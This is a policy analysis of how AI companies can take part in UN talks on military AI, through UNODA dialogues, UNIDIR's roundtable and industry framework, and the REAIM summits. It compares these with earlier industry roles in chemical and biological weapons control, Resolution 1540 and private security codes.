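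In 2025, UNODA also held a separate series of talks, including public webinars, with South Korean funding. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* describes them as a neutral setting in which states could exchange views with industry, researchers and civil society. Such events cost little and can go into detail, but the diplomats who attend may not be the ones who later negotiate, so the negotiators may never hear the engineers' explanations.

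Talks that have something to decide would work better if the open sessions and the drafting took place in the same week. Companies and campaigners would join the open sessions, discuss the same questions as the delegates, and leave when the drafting starts. The chair would then give delegates a short list of the factual points raised, for use when they discussed the text. If a clause depended on a technical point, the chair could send the companies and campaigners a written question overnight. Companies would not need a vote, or even access to the draft before states were ready to share it.

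Even this would leave most of the drafting out of public view. When the Netherlands presented the 2025 resolution, it told the First Committee that it had held bilateral talks, smaller group meetings and open consultations, and had worked with a "cross regional core group", according to a UN transcript. By the time a text reaches a public meeting, its sponsors have settled much of the wording. A company that wants to change a sentence will therefore get further by calling a government in the core group than by speaking in Geneva. Microsoft can easily make that call, but a small firm or campaign group in a country outside the core group probably can't. Keeping the decisions with states does not prevent this, since states make the decisions either way. The sponsors could limit the advantage by publishing any written comments companies send them on the draft.

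### The structured dialogue

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted the third resolution, with 171 of the 193 members voting in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) on the South Korean government's website. This was eight more votes in favour than in the committee a year earlier. The resolution adds a provision for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

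The full Assembly still has to vote on the military AI resolution but is very unlikely to reject it. In 2025 it gave the previous resolution four more votes than the committee had. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan's Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* gives early December as the expected date for the Assembly's vote on another text from the same session.

However large the majority, the major military powers may not cooperate. During the October debate, the United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik. Supporters of international rules plan to meet again in April 2027, at a summit on responsible military AI in Nairobi. Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writing for Just Security, think the June exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum that brings the scattered initiatives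 together, but they expect the great powers' reluctance to make this difficult.

If a more permanent forum could influence a rule, frontier developers would also have a stronger reason to attend, and their opponents a stronger reason to keep them out. The rules for the dialogue therefore matter more to companies than the vote count does, and a delegate who wants companies to take part should check four points.

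1. Whether the dialogue is open to "full participation", the phrase in paragraph 10 of the 2025 resolution. "Consultation" or "as appropriate" would give a chair, or an objecting state, room to narrow it.
2. Whether industry appears by name. If only civil society does, somebody will argue that companies do not belong to it.
3. Which sessions are open. Access to the discussion of norms is worth more than an hour for demonstrations.
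4. What the dialogue has to produce. If the answer is again a factual summary, states can keep the door wide open at little risk. If it is a set of recommendations, they need to agree beforehand on when outsiders leave the room.

The sponsors can also make the dialogue more useful without renegotiating the resolution. They can send developers their questions several months ahead and, if too few answer, publish the names of the developers they asked.

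## Working through UNIDIR: expert forums and voluntary guidelines

Companies can attend General Assembly meetings on military AI only when states agree to open them, but UNIDIR can invite companies itself. It is independent of the UN Secretariat, as its researcher Yasmin Afina explained at a session in Norway recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025). UNIDIR's reports are not binding, so states do not vote on its guest lists or drafts. Its staff can question an engineer in private and publish a proposal without finding wording that 193 governments accept.

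UNIDIR's expert forums let people meet who would be kept apart in formal talks. Russia is generally thought to have kept Microsoft out of the UN's cyber talks, but two Microsoft directors belong to UNIDIR's roundtable on AI, along with Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy, which is part of Russia's foreign ministry. Kozyulin does not negotiate for Russia there, and nothing members say commits their governments or employers.

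### The roundtable with Microsoft

UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, in March 2024. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members and notes that others prefer not to be listed. Six of the 26 work for companies: two at Microsoft and one each at Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defence business and two smaller AI firms, Cassi AI and Advai. The Dutch foreign ministry and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore each have an official on the list. Most of the others are researchers, from countries including China, India, Pakistan and Ecuador.

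The members began by agreeing on six themes: building knowledge, the human element, trust, data practices, managing a system throughout its life, and preventing destabilisation. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2024) presented these themes ahead of the September 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, where UNIDIR and Microsoft also hosted a session on them. UNIDIR then held an open conference on the themes in March 2025. The first three reports in its AISE Markers series, published in June 2026, took stock of the themes (UNIDIR, 2026).

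Almost nobody would object to these themes, so agreement on them proves little. The discussions were more useful when participants described particular problems. At the 2025 conference, Arnaud Valli of Comand AI, a defence software company, warned that developers can lose touch with battlefield conditions (UN News, 2025). At the session in Norway, Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, feared that a commander under pressure would accept an AI system's answer because it confirmed what he already believed. A developer could test for that by giving officers wrong answers that fit their expectations and counting how many they reject.

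George Aden Maggett, an Egyptian Supreme Court judge, asked at the same session who is responsible when technology from rich countries contributes to civilian deaths elsewhere. The speakers agreed that everyone shares responsibility. That does not help a victim's family, who need to know which company or ministry has to answer them.

The roundtable's most visible link to the talks among states is its members. Two of them, Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Jamal Mohamed Hassan of Kenya's defence ministry, were among the 18 introductory speakers UNODA listed for the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. Two other speakers, one from the Russian academy and one from Tsinghua University in Beijing, came from institutions that also have people in the roundtable. UNODA may have known these speakers anyway, but the roundtable had given people from rival countries practice in discussing military AI with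 one another.

The roundtable's influence on what states write is much less certain. The Netherlands, which has an official in the roundtable, led the Assembly's first resolution on military AI a few months after the policy brief appeared. The resolution covered the stages of a system's life, one of the six themes. But the idea was already common. The outcome of the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also called for responsible use throughout a system's life cycle, so the sponsors did not need the roundtable to think of it.

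A lack of money could limit the roundtable's work. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, another member, mentioned funding difficulties in 2025. Eight governments and Microsoft funded the UNIDIR programme behind the roundtable in 2024, so the programme also has a possible conflict of interest.

### The framework for responsible industry behaviour

In February 2026, at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) began drafting a more ambitious project, a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR (2026) announced this as a "launch", but UNIDIR's document of the same name still describes the framework as "proposed" and sets out aims rather than rules. In October, Geiss told reporters that UNIDIR was still developing the framework.

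The framework is for companies that work on AI in the military domain, but UNIDIR also wants it to show governments how to buy responsibly. It clearly covers a defence technology firm that sells a targeting system, and presumably also a frontier developer with a military contract, such as OpenAI. It is less clear what the framework would mean for a developer that publishes a model's weights and never deals with an army. According to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an expert commission's list of military AI systems includes ChatBIT, a Chinese model based on Meta's Llama. Meta publishes the Llama weights, so Chinese researchers did not need a contract with Meta to build on them.

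UNIDIR has identified the stages at which companies' decisions affect how reliable and predictable a military system is. Usable guidelines would have to settle at least one awkward question at each stage.

| Stage | Question to settle |
|---|---|
| Design | Should a developer rule out some military uses before it offers a model for sale? |
| Data | What must a firm disclose about the personal data behind a targeting system? |
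| Testing | Does the developer or the firm that builds the final system test it in battlefield conditions? |
| Sale | Which known failures must the seller reveal to the ministry? |
| Use and support | Who can see the logs, send updates or withdraw the model? |

Geiss said that the guidelines would rest on international law and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, according to Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should prevent harm and account for how it dealt with it. The defence technology firm could apply these principles in four steps to the office model that suggests buildings to bomb.

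1. It measures how often the model misreads an address in the languages and scripts of the conflict.
2. It refuses to supply the system for target lists until the error rate falls below a limit that it has agreed with the ministry.
3. It displays the original message beside each suggestion, so that an officer can check the address.
4. It keeps records that investigators can use after a mistaken strike, and helps to put right any harm it contributed to.

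The firm cannot do all of this alone, because it needs the model's developer to explain known weaknesses and to warn it before an update changes the model's behaviour. The guidelines will be most useful if they divide this work between the two companies, since each could otherwise claim the work was the other's job. They also have to deal with the problem exposed by the Anthropic case, in which the US government treated a developer's continuing ability to update a model as a security risk.

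Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation are the only contributors that UNIDIR has named. Before the announcement in A Coruña, UNIDIR and the human rights office met privately with them and other industry representatives under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. They discussed how people might misuse military AI, gaps in existing checks, and whether the framework was worth having. UNIDIR's account of the meeting does not mention any campaigners or independent testers who could have challenged the companies.

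A wider round of consultations was due in the week of 20 October 2026. It was to include suppliers and investors as well as developers, along with governments, civil society and researchers. ABC News did not name any companies.

Some contributors to the framework have asked UNIDIR not to name them. A company may have good reasons for this, such as a dispute with its own staff over military work. But a diplomat who reads a lenient clause about sellers' duties will want to know whether a seller proposed it. UNIDIR could withhold the names but publish each comment with the type of firm that made it.

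Companies can help write the framework without endorsing it or promising to follow it. This makes it easy for them to join, but a ministry cannot tell from Microsoft's name on the list of contributors whether the company will comply. Voluntary pledges have a mixed record, so UNIDIR should ask companies to adopt the final text separately and say which of their products it covers.

### The Centre of Excellence and its forum

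UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Geneva exchanges. The centre brings together the institute's existing AI work. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who headed the institute's technology programme, promised more engagement with industry and more research on AI agents, biosecurity and proliferation. He also wanted to draw on testing and risk management methods from the civilian AI sector, where he thought the most advanced practice was emerging. Frontier developers would be an obvious source of advice on these methods.

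It has a small team for such a wide subject. Besides Geiss, UNIDIR lists eight people, including a fellow and a research assistant. An advisory council gives expert advice, and a consultative forum is open to governments, companies, international organisations, researchers and civil society.

UNIDIR scheduled the forum's launch for 22 October in New York, with Switzerland and Pakistan as partners. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, reports that the forum cannot bind states or restrict weapons, and that its members are institutions rather than individuals. A company that joins could therefore send a safety engineer to one meeting and a lawyer to the next. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News.

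*UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, lists three tasks for the forum: the industry framework, a lexicon of AI security terms, and the misuse of AI by armed groups. Berliner Zeitung describes these as separate UNIDIR initiatives. The lexicon could prevent misunderstandings. A frontier developer may call a model "safe" because it refuses to help with biological weapons, while an army may use the word for a weapon that does not go off by accident. If a company promises a ministry a "safe" model, both need to know which meaning is intended.

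ABC News reported that all five major nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) had given the centre money, but Berliner Zeitung reported that they were donors to UNIDIR as a whole. The difference matters because the United States and Russia both voted against the Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI. A grant to the centre would suggest that they still saw some value in UN work on the subject, while a general contribution to UNIDIR could just as well reflect an interest in its nuclear or space research.

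Neither newsroom named a company that had joined the forum. On 18 November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review the centre's first six months and present further ways to take part. The event would be a good occasion to publish the membership list and each project's funding.

### UNODA's work with AI engineers

UNODA takes a different approach in its EU-funded programme on responsible innovation, which it runs with SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The programme is for people who build civilian AI. Many of them do not know how others could use their work to threaten peace, or do not think it is their job to prevent this. UNODA offers them a handbook and meets them at their own conferences.

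In September 2025, Google DeepMind and Seoul National University hosted a session at a robotics conference in Seoul, where the speakers included Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind and Charles Ovink of UNODA. They discussed models that can control many kinds of robot, according to UNODA's *Doing Innovation Responsibly* (2025). Such a model might help a care robot lift a patient, but another company could adapt it for an armed robot. Engineers are more likely to consider this possibility before release if somebody raises it while they are designing the model.

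The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, took part in a side event in 2024. Such a body can explain how its members test for common dangers, but it is unlikely to discuss one member's failures in front of diplomats.

Delegates do not usually attend robotics conferences, and nobody there drafts texts for them. The programme's best link to the talks is UNODA itself, which also prepares the Secretary-General's reports and the meeting agendas. If UNODA's staff learned from Google's engineers how easily someone could adapt a robot model, they could put a precise question about it on the next agenda.

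### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments run the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits outside the UN, and companies and researchers attend. Support for the summits' final texts has fallen.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
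| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 | No | No |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the first count and notes that Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not join. Ermert reports that 35 of the 80 states represented signed the 2026 text, which recommends that governments assess the risks of military AI in more detail and document decisions, so that investigators can establish who was responsible for the use of an automated weapon. Both recommendations are modest and the summit was voluntary, yet most states there did not sign, which suggests that moving talks outside the UN may not produce firmer rules.

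The summits give companies and defence officials a place to disagree openly. In A Coruña, Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must always trigger a weapon was outdated, even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that clearly assign responsibility along the chain of command and throughout a system's life. A supplier would learn more about its customer's plans from a remark like that than from a diplomatic text. Some participants also hoped for a shared database of military AI incidents, to which companies could contribute.

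The summits' results can reach the UN more easily than the vote in A Coruña suggests. The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two summits, also lead the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025) describes how the Netherlands presented the work of the summits' expert commission alongside the First Committee in October 2025. UNIDIR has advised each host government and organised regional consultations for the summits. Ideas from these meetings can reach the diplomats who draft the resolutions, though Russia and other states absent from the summits have no say at that stage.

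### Getting private drafts into state decisions

States can ignore a UNIDIR framework even if it is excellent, as they did an earlier set of rules for companies. In 2003 a UN body of human rights experts approved draft norms on the responsibilities of business. The following year the Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, declared that it had not asked for the draft and that the text had no legal standing.

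The Guiding Principles, by contrast, began in 2005, when the Commission on Human Rights asked for a special representative on business and human rights. The Secretary-General appointed John Ruggie, an American political scientist, who consulted governments, companies and campaigners for six years and reported back to states. The Human Rights Council endorsed his principles without a vote in 2011. Expert drafting worked here because governments had requested it and expected a report. UNIDIR presents the industry framework as a joint project with the human rights office and cites no comparable request from states.

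UNIDIR already has ways to inform state decisions. In 2025 it wrote a note to help states prepare their views for the Secretary-General's report (Afina and Persi Paoli 2025) and made its own submission. Its first conference took place shortly before the deadline, and *UNIDIR transcends geopolitical barriers on AI and security* (2026) presents it as a channel into talks between governments. Persi Paoli also spoke at the Geneva exchanges in June 2026. According to Opinio Juris, he argued in the session on proposed norms that states should build on their existing rules for AI in general.

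These contacts show that UNIDIR can get material to delegates, but not that the material changes their positions. The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, was convenient for diplomats already in Geneva. However, it began the day after the exchanges ended, so its conclusions came too late for those talks, though in good time for the October resolution.

The framework could take effect sooner through defence procurement, which does not require a UN decision. A guideline, such as a duty to report serious failures within 72 hours, becomes binding on a supplier if a ministry writes it into the contract. A group of ministries could adopt the same clause so that a company could not avoid it by selling to another country. Large buyers would have to take part for this to affect a frontier developer, because a small ministry may have to accept the company's standard terms.

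States that also want the framework to inform UN rules should include it in the structured dialogue. The sponsors could ask UNIDIR to submit a draft by a fixed date, along with objections from companies and campaigners. Delegates could then mark each clause as acceptable, unacceptable or in need of work, and UNIDIR could publish the results. Even if delegates rejected half the clauses, companies would know which expectations governments shared.

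### Which frontier developers take part

The companies with the most advanced models are largely missing from UNIDIR's public lists. Opinio Juris noted that most large technology companies that supply armed forces also did not actively join the discussion in Geneva.

| Company | Known part in this work |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | Co-founded the roundtable, contributes to the framework and has funded UNIDIR's technology programme |
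| Google | Hosted, with Seoul National University, a robotics session at which UNODA spoke; belongs to the Frontier Model Forum |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Belong to the Frontier Model Forum; not on UNIDIR's public lists |
| DeepSeek | Not on UNIDIR's public lists |

Any of them may be among the unnamed contributors. But governments cannot rely on expertise they do not know about, and Microsoft cannot replace it. Microsoft can explain how it supplies AI to customers. Although it owns part of OpenAI, it cannot answer for OpenAI's unreleased models, nor can it speak for DeepSeek, whose business works differently.

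The missing American developers have a direct interest in the framework, since OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all received US defence contracts in 2025. UNIDIR could ask each of them what it can still see, change or switch off after it delivers a model to a closed military network. An engineer could answer in a few pages without revealing how the company trained the model. DeepSeek could explain what, if anything, it can still do once somebody has downloaded its weights. With these answers, the people drafting the framework could decide which duties belong to the developer and which to the army that uses the model.

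## What earlier arms control talks with industry achieved

Governments have asked companies for help with security rules before, in industries that also had secrets to protect. Chemical manufacturers helped prepare a treaty that lets inspectors into their plants. Drug companies opposed part of a similar inspection system for biology, and the United States then rejected the whole system. Exporters have advised governments on keeping weapons materials from terrorists, and private security firms have accepted outside oversight of their guards. The results depended largely on what the companies stood to gain or lose, and on whether governments already had a rule for them to discuss.

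### The chemical industry and the chemical weapons ban

The Conference on Disarmament had worked on a chemical weapons treaty for years before the industry took much interest. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a UNIDIR guide to the talks, explains that companies became involved around 1987 because a treaty suddenly seemed achievable. In October of that year the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented about 90% of American chemical production, announced its support. It also asked for protection of trade secrets and opposed any expansion of the planned checks on civilian plants.

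Bernauer describes this as a hard choice for companies. Inspections would take up their time, make them spend money, and might let an inspector learn how a process worked. But staying out of the talks also carried risks. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and European firms faced accusations of helping Libya build a chemical weapons plant. Governments were already tightening export controls, so companies probably preferred common rules that they could influence.

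In March 1989 the United States and Australia proposed a conference with industry on trade in the ingredients of chemical weapons. Many non-aligned countries feared it would lead to new export restrictions on them, so Australia changed the conference's subject to support for the treaty. It took place in Canberra that September, with 66 states attending according to Bernauer and 65 governments according to Australia's prime minister, Hawke (1989).

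The chemical companies promised to work with governments towards a complete ban on chemical weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, they represented 95% of the world's chemical producers and had previously disagreed about inspections. Delegates from developing countries were the last to agree because they worried that a ban would slow their economies. The industry's statement therefore also called for free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

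Afterwards, the industry planned a permanent forum in Geneva to advise the negotiators, and the American association announced that 175 firms would voluntarily report suspicious orders to the government. Australia had already decided to set up a national authority to apply the treaty, more than three years before it opened for signature.

Governments and companies also tested inspections at working plants while diplomats could still change the treaty text. Australia submitted a paper on one such trial to the Conference in June 1986, according to a document list kept by CBW Events, and other countries ran their own trials. Plant managers worried about losing secrets could show officials exactly how an inspection might expose them.

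Inspectors who suspect a plant of making a nerve agent may want to enter a room where the company runs a secret process. American chemical companies helped develop the treaty's answer to this problem, known as managed access (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, 2000).

1. The inspectors and the host government negotiate which parts of the plant the inspectors will see and what they will do there.
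2. The host can cover control panels, log off computers, or limit the analysis of a sample to whether it contains a banned or controlled chemical.
3. If the host keeps the inspectors out of the room, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their question in another way, for example by letting them test the waste that comes out of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and now has 193 parties. Each party must declare its relevant chemicals and plants every year, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). The OPCW checks the declarations and sends inspectors.

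Companies report to their own government, which passes the information on. Firms in Britain must supply their data in time for the government to declare each year's activities within 90 days of the year's end, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. For the chemicals with the most civilian uses, the government must also declare the next year's plans at least 60 days before that year starts. The treaty binds the state, which then binds companies through national law. This is a good answer to the objection that disarmament treaties cannot bind companies, provided that states pass the necessary laws.

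The OPCW used to plan 241 industry inspections a year. It carried out fewer during the pandemic, and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. Of those 200, 130 were for plants that make organic chemicals not on any of the treaty's lists. Such a plant must be declared if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. More than 4,000 plants are in this group, so each is inspected about once every 30 years on average. Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals are inspected much more often. The system gives states a reasonable chance of noticing when a large civilian plant has changed its business, but it cannot cover the whole industry.

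Trade gave companies a strong reason to want their governments to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

| List | Examples | Trade with states outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, with almost no civilian use | Banned since 1997 |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients with some civilian uses | Banned since April 2000 |
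| Schedule 3 | Phosgene and other chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

When the US Senate debated ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, companies that had once worried about the cost of inspections were lobbying for them. American manufacturers warned that staying out of the treaty could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force.

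Developing countries gained less from the trade provisions than they had hoped. The Australia Group, made up of mostly Western exporters, kept coordinating its export licences for chemicals despite the Canberra promise of free trade. Its members argue that this fulfils their duty under the treaty never to help anyone make chemical weapons.

The talks were stuck for years over whether inspectors could go anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union, not industry, broke the political deadlock by accepting such inspections in 1987. Companies then helped make the rules workable and the treaty easier to ratify.

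### The drug industry and the failed biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspections. In 1995, its members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The talks collapsed in July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

The American drug industry opposed only parts of the protocol. In August 2000, members of its association, PhRMA, wrote a paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported strong inspections. Klotz and colleagues described each group's position on the three main parts of the draft.

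| Part of the protocol | Drug industry | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations of sites that could make weapons | In favour | In favour |
| Investigations after evidence of a violation | In favour | In favour |
| Visits to check or clarify a declaration, without an accusation | Against | Essential |

Companies objected to the visits because they feared for their secrets and their reputations. A single strain of bacteria can represent much of a company's investment, and an inspector might recognise it or infer how the company grows it. Seachrist, writing for the biotechnology news service BioWorld, reported industry's complaint that a clarification visit was really a "low-hurdle challenge inspection". The company would get the same bad press as one suspected of making weapons, although nobody had accused it of anything.

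In 1994 Russian officials toured a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department handled the visit badly, which made other companies more cautious. Chemical companies, by contrast, had mostly first experienced inspections in trials run by their own governments.

Companies also wanted managed access in the protocol, and the draft included it. The joint paper went further, proposing that American law let the manager of a private site decide what inspectors could see. Site managers know best which information is secret, but a manager with something to hide could use the same power to conceal it. As companies gained more control over visits, it became easier to argue that the visits would find nothing.

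Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, made a broader version of that argument when he announced the rejection. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), published by USINFO, the US government's information service, he said that the draft would not help anyone detect violations and that no changes could repair it. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, which changed often. Inspectors would see only a small sample, mostly in countries unlikely to have a weapons programme. Mahley also said that visits would endanger company secrets and American research on defence against biological weapons.

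When a reporter asked about drug industry pressure, Mahley denied that it had decided the matter (USINFO's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001)). A negotiator would be expected to deny this, but the industry's position supports him. PhRMA accepted declarations and investigations, so if the government had simply been following the industry's wishes, it could have tried to remove only the visits.

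The government also had secrets to protect. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country at the talks and therefore more to lose. In September 2001, The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small plant that could have produced germs and a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The agencies considered the work defensive but would not have wanted to explain it to foreign inspectors.

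Historians and diplomats still disagree about how much the American decision mattered. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) called it a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argued that the talks would have failed anyway because some states wanted to weaken the convention. Mahley's statement gives some support to Ward's view, since he complained that one delegation wanted to delete all protection for commercial secrets and that others wanted to abolish the export controls that Western countries operate outside the treaty.

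On balance, the drug industry weakened the visits and gave the government another argument, but it probably did not cause the rejection. Ministries with their own reasons to avoid inspections can find an industry's objections convenient. The convention still has no inspection system.

Mahley's contrast between chemical and biological inspections is only partly right. He said that inspectors regularly visited every relevant chemical plant, whereas biological inspections would have to rely on random samples. That is true of plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals, but the OPCW inspects only a sample of the thousands of ordinary plants. States accepted this incomplete system because they thought it still made cheating riskier.

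### Exporters and Resolution 1540

Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to have laws to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the materials for making them. Companies ship most of these materials. Pumps, fermenters and machine tools can go to ordinary buyers or dangerous ones, and the exporter's sales staff may be the first to notice an odd order.

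In April 2012 Germany invited industry to a conference in Wiesbaden to discuss the resolution. More than 20 industry associations came, according to UNODA (2012), which organised the event. Germany continued the meetings as the Wiesbaden Process. The 2013 conference dealt with biosecurity, and the 2014 conference with how companies manage compliance.

The German government's *Letter dated 14 March 2016 from the Permanent Representative of Germany* (2016) reports that about 70 people, most of them from industry, attended the fourth conference in November 2015. Officials from Germany, India, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States explained their countries' export rules. The participants saw this as a strong incentive for companies to attend, since exporters depend on such officials for licences. Companies asked for decisions within predictable times. They also wanted countries to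 align their rules, so that a dishonest competitor could not go "licence shopping" in the country with the weakest controls.

The conference produced three papers for the Security Council committee that oversees the resolution. The committee was reviewing how well states had carried it out. One paper advised companies to appoint a senior export control officer and check each sale. Another explained what industry needed from governments, and the third listed new problems in trade controls. Much of the advice was basic, but a small manufacturer without a compliance department could use it.

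One later result came in December 2016, when the Security Council adopted Resolution 2325, which acknowledges industry's "positive role" in carrying out Resolution 1540. The United Nations reported that the committee invited companies to speak in an informal part of its next review in 2022. The conferences also spread to other regions, and over 30 people attended one in Kazakhstan in 2024, according to UNODA's *Regional Industry Outreach Conference for Central Asia and Neighbouring States* (2024).

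The conferences may have contributed to the Council's wording, but the Council had already encouraged its committee to use private expertise in 2011, a year before the first conference. The meetings are much harder to connect with a stopped shipment or a stronger national law. Governments rarely publish the sales they prevent, and a company that refuses a suspicious order may never learn who was behind it. The United Nations (2023) made a more modest claim about a later conference, saying that it helped industry understand the controls. Wiesbaden is therefore a good model for explaining existing rules to companies, but there is little evidence that it led to new ones.

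### Private security companies and their code of conduct

In September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Governments were hiring armed contractors in large numbers, and it was often unclear which country could prosecute them. A year later, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document, which Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had prepared. It restates states' existing legal duties regarding these companies and recommends good practices, such as vetting a company before hiring it. It is not binding, and about 60 states now support it.

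The Montreux Document addresses governments, so Switzerland also worked with companies and campaigners on a code for the companies. The code limits when guards may use force and requires firms to train and vet them. Fifty-eight companies signed in November 2010, and more than 700 had done so by 2013. Signing placed little burden on them because nobody yet checked whether they complied.

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) began that checking in 2013. Governments, companies and civil society groups each hold a third of the seats on its board. It certifies companies, monitors their work and receives complaints about them. Far fewer companies joined it than had signed the code. At the end of October 2025 it had 177 companies, according to ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025): 85 were certified, 22 were in transition and 70 were affiliates, a lower level of membership. It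 also had 60 civil society members and eight governments.

By April 2026 the number of companies had risen to 189, over half of them certified, according to ICoCA's *Q1* (2026) board minutes. Belize and Panama had joined, bringing the number of governments to ten. To be certified, a company must meet an international standard for security operations, usually ISO 18788, and an approved outside body must confirm that it does (ICoCA, *Enhancing Security Standards in Egypt*, 2026).

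Companies join mainly because customers require it. The association's staff told the board that growth came largely from contract requirements, and that customers drove about 90% of demand in the market. Some Swiss embassies require certification, and so do some buyers in Iraq and Somalia. Every security company working on a large oil pipeline in Uganda and Tanzania must be a member. Smaller firms often join at a lower level and work towards certification when they see contracts that require it.

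This gives the code some force without a treaty, but only where customers care about it. The staff admitted that years of trying to recruit governments had produced limited results. They also wanted closer oversight of certified companies that subcontract work to smaller firms. Russia's Wagner Group, the best-known private military force of the past decade, never joined.

The figures do not show whether guards now harm fewer people. The staff told the board that they rarely found serious problems when companies renewed their certificates, and they attributed this to continuous monitoring. Better companies may also be more likely to apply, or the checks may miss some abuses. But a company that loses its certificate can lose a contract, a more immediate risk than anything in the Montreux Document.

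### How the four cases compare

| | Chemical weapons | Biological protocol | Resolution 1540 | Private security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why companies took part | A treaty was close; they wanted to protect secrets, trade and reputation | They feared visits that could expose secrets | National laws already bound them, and they needed licences | Customers demanded it, and scandals had damaged the industry |
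| What they did | Backed the treaty, joined trials, helped write access rules | Accepted two parts of the draft, opposed the third | Shared advice on compliance | Signed a code and joined an association that checks them |
| What resulted | Yearly declarations and about 200 planned industry inspections | No protocol | Conferences, guidance and recognition by the Council | 189 companies, over half certified, but only ten governments |
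| What differs in AI | No agreed list of dangerous capabilities to test for | Far fewer sites can train a frontier model | No shipment to stop when a developer publishes weights | The largest developers can afford to lose a government customer |

In each case the companies responded to something governments or customers could give or withhold. Chemical firms wanted open markets, exporters needed licences and security firms wanted contracts. Drug companies, by contrast, could expect little benefit from the visits they opposed. Moral pressure also mattered, particularly after the chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war and the killings in Baghdad, but it had most effect when companies also had a commercial reason to act.

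### What carries over to AI

Mahley's explanation of why inspections suited chemistry better than biology is a useful test for AI, even if he overstated the difference. Manufacturers make the main ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant looks suspicious. Developers likewise train frontier models in a limited number of very large data centres, which need far more electricity than an ordinary office building. States could reasonably ask for declarations of these data centres.

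Checking how a model is used is more like checking biological work. A developer trains a model once, but its customers may run it in thousands of places, and anyone can download a model with published weights. An inspector at a data centre would see the same chips whether the model was sorting invoices or choosing targets. The customer would know which, and sometimes the developer would too. A treaty that relied on visits to data centres would miss most of what disarmament delegates want to know about military use.

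Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for chemical weapons, because models can be copied. The OPCW confirmed in 2023 that states had destroyed the last of their declared chemical stockpiles, a process its inspectors could watch and measure. No inspector could confirm that a company had deleted every copy of a model, especially after publication. Rules for AI therefore have to focus more on the period before release.

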